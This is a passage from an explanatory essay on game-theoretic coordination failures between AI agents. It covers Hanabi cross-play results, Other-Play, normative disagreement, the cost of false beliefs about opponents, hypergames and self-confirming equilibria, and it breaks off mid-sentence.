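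His own example is a lopsided version of Chicken. If player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight, they get −1.5 and 2. If player 1 goes straight and player 2 swerves, they get 5 and −1. When they play repeatedly, the folk theorem makes a wide range of arrangements into equilibria, including these:

| Arrangement | Player 1's average | Player 2's average | What a developer could say for it |
|---|---|---|---|
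| They take turns | 1.75 | 0.5 | Both go straight equally often |
| Player 2 goes straight 12 times for every 7 by player 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | Both earn the same |
| Player 1 always goes straight | 5 | −1 | The total is larger than in the other two |

Clifton gives taking turns and equal payoffs as competing ideas of fairness. He adds that player 2 might insist on more than either would give it, because it can limit player 1's payoff to −1.5, while player 1 can only limit player 2's to −1.

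Suppose two developers both set out to be fair. Player 1's developer deploys an agent that takes turns, player 2's developer deploys one that equalizes payoffs, and each agent punishes any departure from its own schedule by going straight. Before long the agents will disagree about whose turn it is, punish each other, and keep crashing.

### Twelve Hanabi players per method

The clearest measurements of this kind of failure come from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The players build a stack of cards in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Nobody can see their own cards. A player can spend a turn on a hint that points out all the cards of one colour or one number in the partner's hand, and the partner can infer more from the choice of hint. The game ends early if the players make three mistakes.

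Most Hanabi programs learn by self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested such agents with partners from other training runs, which is called cross-play. They compared SAD, then the leading learning method for the game, with three variants of it. One added training in predicting whether each card was safe to play, one added the researchers' own technique, Other-Play, and one added both. They trained 12 agents with each of the four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds. Every possible pair of agents trained with the same method then played 10,000 games.

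| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Each method's results form an empirical game with a 12-by-12 payoff table, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores everywhere else. The four methods' average self-play scores are within 0.16 points of each other, so an evaluator who looked only at the diagonal would find little difference between them. In cross-play, however, the best method scores almost nine times as much as the worst.

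SAD agents from different training runs fail when paired because they invent private codes. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Each code works well between copies of the same agent.

This is a purer case of coordination failure than Chicken, because Hanabi players share a single score and so have no conflicting interests. They also know the rules exactly, and their developers used the same method. They lack only a way to agree on one of many equally good codes.

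### How Other-Play avoids arbitrary codes

Hu and colleagues explain their technique with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, both get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

An agent that learns by self-play settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, and it scores 1 when paired with a copy of itself. Another training run will probably settle on a different lever. Since nothing distinguishes the nine from one another, two separately trained agents that each pick one of them will match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would do far better if both picked the lever that pays 0.9, which stands out because no other lever has that payoff.

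Other-Play finds this answer by using the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a way of relabelling the actions and situations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. Self-play looks for a pair of policies $(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ with the highest shared reward $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play instead looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J\left(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\right)\right]$$

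where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after a random relabelling. If both policies choose lever 3, the relabelling moves the partner's choice to any of the nine equivalent levers, and the average reward drops to 0.11. No relabelling can move the lever that pays 0.9.

In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. During training, each agent sees its own independent shuffle of the colours, so a code such as "red means discard" stops working because the partner may see red cards as blue.

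Hu and colleagues prove that if one developer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that no other shared rule would give them a better result. The proof assumes that the developers know all the symmetries and that the actions carry no meaningful labels.

In practice, Other-Play still allows private codes that treat all the colours alike. The researchers found an agent that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't change this code, but an unfamiliar partner won't understand it. Agents with the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly, and different codes began to appear as the networks grew more complex.

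Finding a game's symmetries can also be hard. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, use a method that doesn't need them. In k-level reasoning, the lowest level plays without any strategy, the next level learns to play well with the lowest, and so on, which gives agents less opportunity to invent a code. Hu and colleagues had tried similar ideas and reported that none produced high cross-play scores. Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time and got results competitive with other methods, including when their agents were paired with a bot that imitates human play.

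*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) has agents discover symmetries under a looser definition: a relabelling only has to preserve the score of agents that already play optimally with their own partners. Using just 11 of these learned symmetries improved cross-play. Agents can also apply them after training to reduce arbitrary choices in a finished policy.

People have an advantage over agents trained in this way because they can use labels. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both think of the same landmark. Language models read labels too, and models that learned from much the same text might well choose the same lever if the levers had names. That would help them in games where any shared choice will do, but it wouldn't make either driver in Chicken more willing to swerve.

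### From other seeds to other people

Cross-play between training runs is easy to run, and Hu and colleagues use it as a stand-in for tests with people. They reason that agents that can't coordinate with agents from another run of the same method are unlikely to coordinate with anyone else. A low score therefore suggests that the agents would also coordinate poorly with people, though a high score could still be misleading.

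They also tested the Other-Play bot and the leading self-play bot with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with each bot, and each deal was played once with each bot, by different people. The Other-Play bot averaged 15.75 points, compared with 9.15 for the self-play bot. It scored higher on 15 of the 20 deals and lower on three. Mistakes ended 85 per cent of games early with the self-play bot and 45 per cent with the Other-Play bot.

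The self-play bot had done much better in cross-play, scoring 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, compared with 23.99 with its own copy. With people it scored less than half as much as in cross-play, so an evaluator who took the three-point drop as a sign that it could play with strangers would have been wrong. The humans' own mistakes must account for some of the loss, but they affect both bots, so they can't explain the 6.6-point gap between the two. With only 20 people, the size of that gap is uncertain, though its direction is fairly clear.

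The result of a cross-play test depends on how different the partners are. Agents that share a method, a network design and all their settings may agree on a code for reasons that wouldn't apply to anyone else's agent. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how well coordination methods work when their implementation details differ.

In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues found a similar result in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained by self-play did worse when paired with people than agents that had practised with a model of human play. Clifton comments that human imperfection is only part of the problem, since two flawless players can also fail if they follow different equilibria.

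Anton Bakhtin and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2021 in Diplomacy, where players compete. They trained an agent from scratch for the version without communication, and its style of play was incompatible with that of agents whose training had started from human games. The guarantee for equilibrium play in chess or Go doesn't extend to a game with seven players, so an agent can play well among agents trained the same way but poorly among people.

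### When the agents want different outcomes

Other-Play relies on the partners sharing one reward. To see what goes wrong without it, apply the same idea to the version of Chicken used throughout, where a crash costs 12. The two drivers are interchangeable, so relabelling means that both must follow the same policy. If each swerves with probability $s$, the gains and losses from one driver going straight cancel out on average, and each driver expects

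$$-12(1-s)^2$$

This is highest when $s = 1$, meaning both drivers always swerve. But that isn't an equilibrium, so a developer who expects an Other-Play agent in the other car will do better by deploying one that goes straight. In Hanabi nobody would want to deviate like this, because the players share a single score.

In Clifton's lopsided Chicken, Other-Play reduces to ordinary self-play. The players' payoffs differ, so swapping the players changes the game and isn't a symmetry, which leaves no relabelling to average over. The developers could give both agents a shared reward, such as the sum of the payoffs, but then player 1 would go straight every time, and player 2's developer has no reason to accept that.

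*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies games of this sort, in which the players all want an agreement but prefer different ones. In the symmetrical concert game from the first section, tossing a fair coin is the obvious compromise and is fair by every impartial standard. In the paper's asymmetric version, both players get 2 at Stravinsky, while at Bach the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If they go to different concerts, both still get 0.

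| Agreement | First player | Second player | Standard it satisfies best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4 | 1 | Largest total (5) |
| Always Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | Most for the worse-off player (2) |
| Toss a fair coin | 3 | 1.5 | Largest product (4.5) |

All three standards are impartial and have respectable defenders. A developer who prefers one of them isn't being greedy, but if one agent insists on Bach and the other on Stravinsky, both get nothing.

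Conditional promises don't solve this problem. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that agents can escape a prisoner's dilemma if they can credibly promise to cooperate when the others do. In that game they agree on which outcome would be better, but in Chicken they would still have to settle which outcome to promise.

Stastny and colleagues tested the effect of disagreement by training agents separately on four repeated games and then pairing them. They used two learning methods. One, called LOLA, makes an agent account for how its actions will change what its partner learns. The other is a form of tit-for-tat that cooperates according to a fairness standard chosen in advance and punishes departures from it.

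Two of the games, including the prisoner's dilemma, have one obvious way to cooperate, and separately trained agents usually found it. The other two have several ways to cooperate, which favor different players. In those games, agents with the same standard of fairness did slightly worse in cross-play than in self-play, and agents with different standards did much worse.

In one of these games, two players collect coins on a grid. They can collect a shared coin only by reaching it together, and it is worth more to one of them than to the other. They can also collect private coins alone, which tempts them to stop cooperating. An agent that maximizes the players' total payoff always goes for the shared coin, while an agent that dislikes inequality sometimes lets the player who gains less from sharing take a private coin.

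The researchers score a pair of agents from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best possible result by either standard. Separately trained agents scored 0.82 when both maximized the total and 0.95 when both limited inequality. With one agent of each kind, the score was 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when they swapped places. This is probably because the standards clash only when the player who gains less from sharing expects compensation. That player then takes a private coin, and its partner punishes this as cheating. In the other arrangement, one player would allow compensation but the other never claims it. If so, averaging the scores from the two arrangements would hide both a near-total failure and a near-perfect result.

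### The price of flexibility

Stastny and colleagues propose agents that each keep a list of several acceptable standards. When such an agent detects that its partner is following a different standard, it picks again at random from its list instead of punishing the partner. It still punishes behaviour that fits no standard on the list. In the arrangement that scored 0.12, making the inequality-averse agent flexible in this way raised the score to 0.69, and making the other agent flexible raised it to 0.91. Pairs failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common.

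But a flexible agent always ends up giving way to a stubborn one. In the unequal concert game, two flexible agents that pick at random until they agree get 3 and 1.5 on average, ignoring the few rounds this takes. If the first developer deploys an agent that insists on Bach, it gets 4 against a flexible partner instead of 3. If the second deploys one that insists on Stravinsky, it gets 2 instead of 1.5. If both agents are stubborn, both get 0. Each developer does best when its agent is stubborn and the other is flexible, and worst when both are stubborn, so the developers are already playing Chicken when they choose which agents to deploy.

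Punishment can make the clash worse. Stastny and colleagues prove that in a large class of repeated games, two agents can each be optimal by their own developer's standard and still end up punishing each other forever. From some round on, neither gets more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it. Each agent adopted its threat to protect an agreement, and the threat works as intended when both agents have the same agreement in mind.

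Their experiments use small games and only two standards, which the researchers wrote in by hand. The tit-for-tat agents also know each other's payoffs exactly, which competing companies' agents normally wouldn't. We can't estimate from these results how often commercial agents would clash. But the results show that an agent successfully trained to cooperate may not cooperate with an agent somebody else trained to do the same.

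### Is the problem just not knowing your partner?

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the Overcooked study, summarized Clifton's post for the *Alignment Newsletter*. He agreed that the problem was hard but preferred to say simply that what an agent should do depends heavily on who its partner is, and that an agent can do arbitrarily badly if it is wrong about this. In the comments on the post, he argued that talk of equilibria adds little to this description and may encourage solutions that work only for perfectly rational agents.

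Shah did see one benefit in the formal version: it would persuade people who expect Bayesian reasoning to solve the problem. Clifton replied that this was a major part of his purpose. An agent can reason perfectly from its beliefs and still crash, because it can't work out from reasoning alone which of several equilibria its partner is in. Another commenter added that a solution should work for ideal agents before anyone tries to make it robust to errors.

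They also disagreed about how much developers can do in advance. Clifton pointed out that developers, unlike strangers who meet by chance, can make sure their agents know what kind of partner to expect. Shah answered that developers who could coordinate that fully might as well deploy a single agent. The other commenter replied that coordination comes in degrees. Developers may have time to agree on a few important points but not on every situation their agents could face, and an agent can know a lot about its partner and still fail to coordinate.

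The Hanabi results support that reply. A SAD agent and its partner share a goal, rules and a learning method, yet together they score about a tenth of what each scores with its own copy. Shah is right that each agent lacks a fact about its partner, but Clifton's description better identifies that fact, and therefore what the developers need to agree on.

The two descriptions also suggest different remedies. Shah's suggests learning about partners from data, as the Overcooked researchers did with human players. That makes sense when the partners are members of the public, who can't all agree on a convention beforehand. Clifton's suggests agreements between developers, and he lists several, each requiring less cooperation than the one before. Developers could build one agent together, choose a set of agents that are in equilibrium with one another, or agree only on how their agents will settle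 high-stakes disputes.

The two companies with the turn-taking cars would only need to agree that the first car swerves in odd rounds. The developers in lopsided Chicken would have to bargain over whose idea of fairness to use, but they could do that before deploying their agents.

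## How much can a false belief about an opponent cost?

The agents that crashed in the previous section were completely wrong about each other's plans, but a much smaller mistake can also lower an agent's payoff. In Chicken, going straight is the better choice if the other driver swerves more than about 91.7 per cent of the time. A driver who believes he swerves 95 per cent of the time expects 0.35 from going straight and −0.05 from swerving, so she goes straight. If he really swerves 90 per cent of the time, she averages −0.3 by going straight, which is 0.2 per game worse than the −0.1 she would have averaged by swerving.

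A larger mistake can do her no harm. If she thinks he swerves 99 per cent of the time and the truth is 92 per cent, going straight is the better choice either way. She expects a payoff of 0.87 and gets −0.04 on average, but swerving would have been worse.

### Kinds of mistake

She can be wrong about more than how often he swerves. In each row below she goes straight because she expects him to swerve.

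| What she is wrong about | Example | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|
| His strategy | She thinks he swerves 95% of the time, but he does so 90% of the time | 0.2 |
| His payoffs | His car is armoured, so a crash costs him nothing and he always goes straight | 11 |
| His rationality | His software is faulty and chooses at random | 5 |
| His beliefs | She announces that she will go straight, but he thinks she is bluffing and goes straight too | 11 |
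| The game | She thinks they will meet once, but they will meet again and he retaliates | Depends on how long they play |

In a single round, the first four mistakes hurt her only by making her mispredict what he will do. If she misjudges his payoffs but still correctly predicts how often he swerves, she loses nothing.

An evaluator can make the same mistakes independently of the agent. Suppose the driver correctly expects opponents to swerve 90 per cent of the time and so swerves herself, but the evaluator rates her against opponents who swerve 95 per cent of the time. Swerving then gets a rating of −0.05 and going straight gets 0.35, so the driver with the accurate belief gets the lower rating. If the driver and the evaluator both expect 95 per cent, she goes straight, gets the top rating and loses 0.2 per game once she meets real opponents. More tests against the same assumed opponents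 would not reveal the problem. In the first section, the bargaining agent that relied on equilibrium calculations alone had a false belief itself, whereas judging Hanabi bots by self-play is an evaluator's mistake.

### A limit on the loss

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, gives a general limit on how much payoff an agent can lose in a single round because of a wrong forecast. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an agent that responds optimally to a wrong forecast loses at most twice the total variation distance between the forecast and the true probabilities. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. In Chicken the other driver has only two moves, so the distance between forecasts of 95 and 90 per cent for the same move is 0.05.

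To see why, call the forecast $q$, the truth $p$ and the distance $d$. Replacing $q$ with $p$ changes the expected payoff of any fixed strategy by at most $d$, because at worst a probability of $d$ moves from outcomes worth 1 to outcomes worth 0. Let $a$ be the strategy the agent chose and $b$ the one that is best against the truth. Then

$$u(a,p) \;\ge\; u(a,q) - d \;\ge\; u(b,q) - d \;\ge\; u(b,p) - 2d$$

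The first and last steps each replace one forecast with the other, which adds at most $d$ to the limit. The middle step holds because $a$ was the best response to $q$. If the agent's choice was only within $\xi$ of the best response to its forecast, the limit becomes $\xi + 2d$.

An agent can lose the full amount. Suppose two players each get 1 if they pull the same one of two levers and 0 otherwise. One player thinks her partner is equally likely to pull either, so she is indifferent and pulls the left one, but he always pulls the right one. The distance between her belief and his actual strategy is 1/2, and she gets 0 when she could have got 1.

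For payoffs on another scale, the limit is multiplied by the gap between the best and worst payoffs. This gap is 13 in Chicken, so the limit for the driver in the first example is 2 × 0.05 × 13 = 1.3. She lost only 0.2. The advantage of going straight is $12s - 11$, where $s$ is the probability that the other driver swerves. She believed $s$ was 0.95, which would have made going straight better by 0.4, but it was 0.90, which made going straight worse by 0.2. The better an agent's chosen strategy looks compared with the alternatives, the larger the error it can make before it loses anything.

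By the same reasoning, an error of $d$ in the evaluator's assumption about how the opponents behave changes each payoff rating by at most $d$ times the payoff range. Two agents whose ratings differ by more than twice that amount therefore keep their order.

The limit is not very reassuring when one outcome is disastrous. If a crash meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 12, a driver who was certain that the other would swerve would lose 49 per game on average when the other did so 95 per cent of the time. Small errors also add up across opponents, because the forecast has to cover their combined behaviour. Someone who is sure that ten independent drivers will all swerve, when each does so 95 per cent of the time, is off by five percentage points about each driver and by 40 points about all ten.

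### When the forecast stops at the next move

Suppose the drivers play repeatedly, and the second one retaliates like the program in the folk theorem example, going straight forever once the first has done so. Her forecast that he will swerve in the first round is exactly right, so the distance is 0 and the limit allows no loss. She responds by going straight and gains 1. But if each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, his retaliation brings her total down to −8, compared with 0 if she had kept swerving. She loses because she was wrong about how her move would change his later ones.

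The inequality still holds if the forecast covers the opponent's whole plan for every round, but it is then almost uninformative. A driver who always swerves and one who swerves until provoked have different plans, so the distance between the plans is 1, the maximum, even though nobody could tell the drivers apart by watching them until somebody goes straight.

Kang analyses language-model agents that predict their opponents' next move and respond to it. Under certain assumptions about what they can learn, these agents eventually reach an equilibrium of the single round. The result doesn't extend to equilibria that rely on future rewards and punishments, which require an agent to predict how its opponents will react over time. Kang reports that the theoretical predictions held in simulations where the model Qwen 3.5-27B played copies of itself in five repeated games.

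### Beliefs about beliefs

Players often have private information, such as how much a crash would cost them. The standard way to analyse such games is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s. Each player has a type, which stands for whatever only that player knows, and a strategy states what each type will do. All players start from the same probabilities over types, called a common prior. In equilibrium, no type of any player can gain by switching to another action $a_i$:

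$$\sum_{\tau_{-i}} P(\tau_{-i}\mid\tau_i)\,u_i\big(s_i(\tau_i),s_{-i}(\tau_{-i});\tau\big)\;\ge\;\sum_{\tau_{-i}} P(\tau_{-i}\mid\tau_i)\,u_i\big(a_i,s_{-i}(\tau_{-i});\tau\big)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is player $i$'s type, $\tau_{-i}$ the types of the others, $s_i$ player $i$'s strategy and $P$ the common prior.

Suppose one in ten second drivers has an armoured car and the first driver can't see which ones do. Armoured drivers always go straight, so at most 90 per cent of second drivers will swerve. That is below 91.7 per cent, so the first driver always swerves. The ordinary second drivers can work this out, so they go straight too. This is the game's only equilibrium, and in it ordinary drivers benefit from the existence of armoured ones.

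The result depends on the common prior. An ordinary driver may go straight because he thinks the other driver believes that one car in ten is armoured. If she actually believes it is one in a hundred, going straight can be part of an equilibrium for her too, and they may crash. Without a common prior, he needs a belief about her belief, a belief about what she thinks he believes, and so on, whereas a common prior determines all of these from one set of probabilities.

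Clifton doubts that AI agents from different developers will have a common prior unless the developers arrange it. Several priors can be reasonable, an agent's beliefs may be a complicated property of a neural network, and private information is hard to infer from behaviour.

In his example, one agent, the threatener, demands resources from another, the target, and threatens to do something terrible if the target refuses. The target can't tell whether the threatener has really committed itself to this or is bluffing. Suppose the target gets −2 by giving in, −10 if it refuses and the threatener acts, and 0 if it refuses a bluffer. If the target thinks the commitment is real with probability $p$, its expected payoff from refusing is $-10p$, so it gives in when $p$ is above 0.2.

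If the threatener has to carry out its threat, both sides get their worst outcome. A threatener that can commit itself will therefore do so only if it expects the target to give in. To decide, it needs a guess $\hat p$ of $p$.

| Threatener's guess, $\hat p$ | Target's actual belief, $p$ | Result when commitment is possible | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | The target gives in | −2 |
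| 10% | 10% | No threat | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | The target refuses and the threatener acts | −10 |
| 10% | 50% | No threat | 0 |

The worst outcome therefore happens exactly when

$$p \;<\; \frac{V_{\text{give in}}}{V_{\text{carry out}}} \;<\; \hat p$$

where the $V$s are the target's payoffs of −2 and −10, so the ratio is 0.2. The condition in Clifton's post covers only half of this. The target's belief cancels out of his inequality, which leaves $\hat p > 0.2$. That is enough for the threatener to make the threat, but not for the target to refuse. His conclusion that nobody ever carries out a threat when the two probabilities agree is correct under the full condition.

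The target in the third row may not be mistaken. If only one threatener in ten is really committed, a target loses 1 on average by refusing and 2 by giving in, so this target made a sensible choice and was unlucky. The threatener holds the false belief, which is about what the target believes. Even a small error would lead to the same disaster, such as guessing that the target puts the chance of commitment at 21 per cent when the target puts it at 19. The limit in the previous subsection applies to forecasts of behaviour, and here an error of two percentage points about a belief makes the forecast of behaviour completely wrong.

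In the comments on Clifton's post, Rohin Shah noted that one agent's knowledge of the other can be enough to prevent a threat from being carried out. A threatener would not make the threat if it knew the target saw a 10 per cent chance that the commitment was real, and a target would give in if it knew the commitment was real.

Agreeing on a prior avoids the worst outcome, but the two agents want to agree on different numbers. The target pays 2 if they settle on 50 per cent and nothing if they settle on 10 per cent. Clifton points out that the target would therefore want to understate its belief, so asking both agents and averaging their answers may not work. He suggests that developers agree beforehand on how to calculate the probability from data both agents can see, at least for high-stakes encounters.

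### Playing different games

Agents can also disagree about what game they are in. Peter Bennett developed hypergame theory in the late 1970s to describe such cases, and *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) reviews 49 studies that use it. In a hypergame, each player has their own version of the game, with its own players, actions and preferences. A player's version can leave out something real, include something that doesn't exist, or get a detail wrong.

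Their example is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the second player doesn't know that scissors is allowed. With the usual payoffs, paper is the better of the two moves she knows about, so she always plays it. If the first player doesn't realize this and plays each move a third of the time, she breaks even on average and her ignorance does her no harm. If he does realize it, he plays scissors every time and she loses 1 per game.

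The researchers call the first case a first-level hypergame, because neither player knows that they see the game differently, and the second a second-level hypergame, because one player knows. They liken the example to a hypergame study of the fall of France in 1940, when French commanders had largely discounted a major German attack through the Ardennes. A Bayesian game can allow for an opponent with an unusual option, but only if someone thinks to include that option in the model.

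Players with different versions of the game can still be in equilibrium. In a hypergame Nash equilibrium, the players' joint action is an equilibrium in every player's own version. Suppose the first driver in Chicken thinks the second driver's car is ordinary, but it is armoured. She swerves, he goes straight, and this is an equilibrium whichever car he has. Nothing surprises her, so she has no reason to revise her belief.

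Hypergame analyses usually rank outcomes instead of giving them numerical payoffs. They can therefore show that a player will be surprised by the outcome, but not how much the player will lose as a result.

### Predicted and actual results

In *Game-to-Real Gap* (Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), each player works out the equilibrium of the game it believes it is in and plays its own part in that equilibrium. The game-to-real gap is the cost a player actually incurs minus the cost it predicted.

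They study network games, in which players affect one another through a web of connections, like firms in a supply chain. In the simplest version, player $i$ chooses a number $u_i$, such as how much to produce, and its cost is

$$J_i = \tfrac12 u_i^2 - u_i\Big(\sum_j P_{ij}u_j + \varepsilon_i\Big)$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the effect of player $j$'s choice on player $i$'s reward, and $\varepsilon_i$ is an outside influence, such as demand. Each player knows its own cost function but may be wrong about the others'. The researchers assume that each believed game has exactly one equilibrium, so the players never face a choice between equilibria and the whole gap comes from their different beliefs.

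The cost depends on the other players' choices in a simple way, so the gap is

$$J_i^{\text{actual}} - J_i^{\text{predicted}} = u_i \sum_j P_{ij}\,(\hat u_j - u_j)$$

where $\hat u_j$ is what player $i$ expected player $j$ to do. The paper's main theorem expresses this in terms of the players' different forecasts of the outside influences.

Even a tiny disagreement can provably produce an arbitrarily large gap for every player. The proof uses three players in a ring. Each player's reward depends, with strength $\gamma$, on the choice of the player before it. Suppose each player correctly puts its own outside influence at 0.9 but thinks the others' are 1. The table gives payoffs instead of costs, so higher numbers are better.

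| Strength, $\gamma$ | Predicted payoff | Actual payoff | Gap | Extra payoff from the best response | Payoff if all beliefs were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 1.70 | 0.08 | 0.001 | 1.62 |
| 0.9 | 46.4 | 45.8 | 0.6 | 0.002 | 40.5 |
| 0.99 | 4,669 | 4,663 | 6.4 | 0.002 | 4,050 |

The gap grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but the payoffs grow even faster, so the gap falls from about 5 per cent of the predicted payoff to about 0.1 per cent. A player who knew what the others would do could gain only about 0.002 by changing its own choice. All three players also receive higher payoffs than they would if everyone's beliefs were correct, because each player's optimism leads it to do more, which benefits the next player in the ring. A large gap is therefore evidence of a bad prediction, but not necessarily of harm.

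The researchers make the same claim about disagreements over the strength of the connections. The example in their proof produces a large gap for only one of its three players, while the other two get exactly what they predicted. But giving all three players the same outside influence makes the gap large for each of them, so the claim is still true.

In simulations on random networks, greater disagreement spread the results in both directions, and some players did better than they had predicted. As disagreement grew, the median player's result improved slightly relative to its prediction when players disagreed only about the strength of the connections, but worsened when they also disagreed about the outside influences.

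The gap can help a developer decide which beliefs to check first. In a ten-player example, player 4 overestimates the outside influence on one other player by 1. The gap is 3.783 if the mistake is about player 3 and 3.111 if it is about player 5, even though player 5 is the most central player by a standard measure of how widely effects spread through the network. Player 4 would therefore benefit more from better information about player 3, because the gap reflects how the mistake affects player 4's forecasts of the players it depends on.

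## Why can a false belief survive any amount of data?

Some false beliefs last however long people play. A player may never make the move that would expose the mistake, two explanations may fit the evidence equally well, or the truth may not be among the possibilities the player considers. Other mistakes can be corrected by counting. For example, a driver who thinks that other drivers swerve 95 per cent of the time, when they swerve 90 per cent of the time, will usually have enough data to correct her mistake after a few hundred games.

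### Moves that nobody tries

Suppose the second driver in Chicken sees what the first driver does before he chooses. If she swerves, he goes straight, and if she goes straight, he swerves to avoid a crash. But she wrongly thinks he is reckless and will go straight whatever she does.

| Her move | What she expects him to do | Payoff she expects | What he would really do | Payoff she would really get |
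|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | Go straight | −1 | Go straight | −1 |
| Go straight | Go straight | −12 | Swerve | +1 |

She swerves and he goes straight in every game, as she predicted, so she could play a million games without learning that the bottom row is wrong.

Fudenberg and Levine (1993) define this kind of outcome in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. Each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about every situation that arises, but can be wrong about situations that never do. The two drivers are not in a Nash equilibrium, because the first could gain 2 per game by going straight.

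She could find out whether he will swerve by driving straight once, but the experiment may not look worthwhile to her. If he crashes into her, she loses 11 once. If he swerves, she gains 2 in this game and every later one, which is worth 20 in total if each game counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. She should therefore try it only if she thinks the chance that he will swerve is more than 11 in 31, or about 35 per cent. A driver who puts the chance at 30 per cent is right not to experiment, given what she believes, so she never learns what he would have done.

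She could also work out the answer if she knew his payoffs. He prefers −1 to −12, so he would swerve. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) develops a stricter version of the concept, in which players use what they know about each other's payoffs to form beliefs about moves they haven't seen.

An evaluator who looked only at the drivers' moves would see nothing odd, since one driver also swerves while the other goes straight in a Nash equilibrium. With three players, false beliefs can support behaviour that no Nash equilibrium allows. Suppose two firms get 1 each while they keep to a deal. If either breaks it, an arbitrator who can't tell which firm broke it awards 3 to one firm and nothing to the other. Each firm expects the arbitrator to favour its rival, so both keep to the deal and never learn whom the arbitrator would favour. If both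 had correct beliefs about the arbitrator, at least one firm would see that it had at least a 50 per cent chance of winning the 3, and it would break the deal.

### Two explanations for the same refusals

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share $s$ of a pot worth 1. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest, and if not, both get nothing. People often refuse low offers. They may resent unfairness, or they may want a reputation for refusing bad deals.

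In the model in Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021), offers below 0.4 are unfair. Accepting an unfair offer $s$ lowers the responder's payoff by $F$ because of resentment, and refusing it is worth $I$ in better offers later. The responder therefore accepts it only if $s > F + I$. Proposers who watch the responder can work out the sum of $F$ and $I$, but not how much each contributes.

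| Explanation | $F$ | $I$ | Accepts offers above, if reputation matters | Accepts offers above, in a one-off game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fairness | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Mostly reputation | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The two explanations predict exactly the same behaviour while reputation matters, so a proposer who initially gives the reputation explanation a 90 per cent chance will still give it 90 per cent after watching any number of these games.

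Now suppose the two meet only once, and both know that the responder's reputation doesn't matter. To the proposer, an offer just above 0.05 has a 90 per cent chance of leaving it with almost 0.95, so the offer looks worth about 0.855. An offer just above 0.15 would be accepted under either explanation and is worth about 0.85. The proposer makes the lower offer because it looks better by about 0.005. If the fairness explanation is true, the responder refuses, and the proposer gets nothing instead of about 0.85.

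Clifton acknowledges that he chose the 90 per cent prior to produce a bad outcome. At even odds, the proposer expects only 0.475 from the lower offer, so it makes the higher one, which the responder accepts. The proposer switches to the lower offer only when the prior exceeds about 89.5 per cent. The example shows that the prior can permanently determine the result, but not how often real agents have priors this far from the truth.

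He thinks the problem is worse with strategic opponents than when inferring one person's preferences. There are more models to choose between, because an opponent's behaviour depends on its own model of others. Opponents may also hide their motives deliberately; for example, a responder who doesn't mind unfairness gains by behaving as if it does.

Clifton suggests giving agents better priors and making sure they can reason over many models that fit the data equally well. Of these two, only better priors would have helped in this example, because the proposer did average over both explanations. Caution would also have helped, because an offer just above 0.2 is safe however the responder's motives divide between $F$ and $I$, and it earns only 0.05 less than the best possible offer.

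### When the truth is not on the list

Experimenting can correct the first driver's belief only if she can understand the result. Suppose her software goes straight at random in one game out of 20. The second driver sees this and swerves each time. But she assumes that he chooses without seeing her move, so she tries to learn only how often he swerves, which is 5 per cent of the time. She therefore expects −11.35 from going straight and −0.95 from swerving, and she keeps swerving whenever the software lets her choose.

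In 1,000 games with 50 such experiments, she has earned +1 every time she went straight and −1 every time she swerved. If her assumption were right, the chance of his 50 swerves falling in exactly the 50 games where she went straight would be about 1 in $10^{85}$. Bayes' rule doesn't help her, because it only compares her hypotheses with one another, and the coincidence is equally unlikely under all of them.

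She has a misspecified model, meaning a set of hypotheses that does not contain the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2014) describe where learning of this kind can settle in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, which they name partly after Robert Berk, a statistician who studied it in the 1960s. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given their beliefs, and they believe only the hypotheses that best fit the data. For a player with no private information, the misfit of hypothesis $\theta$ is

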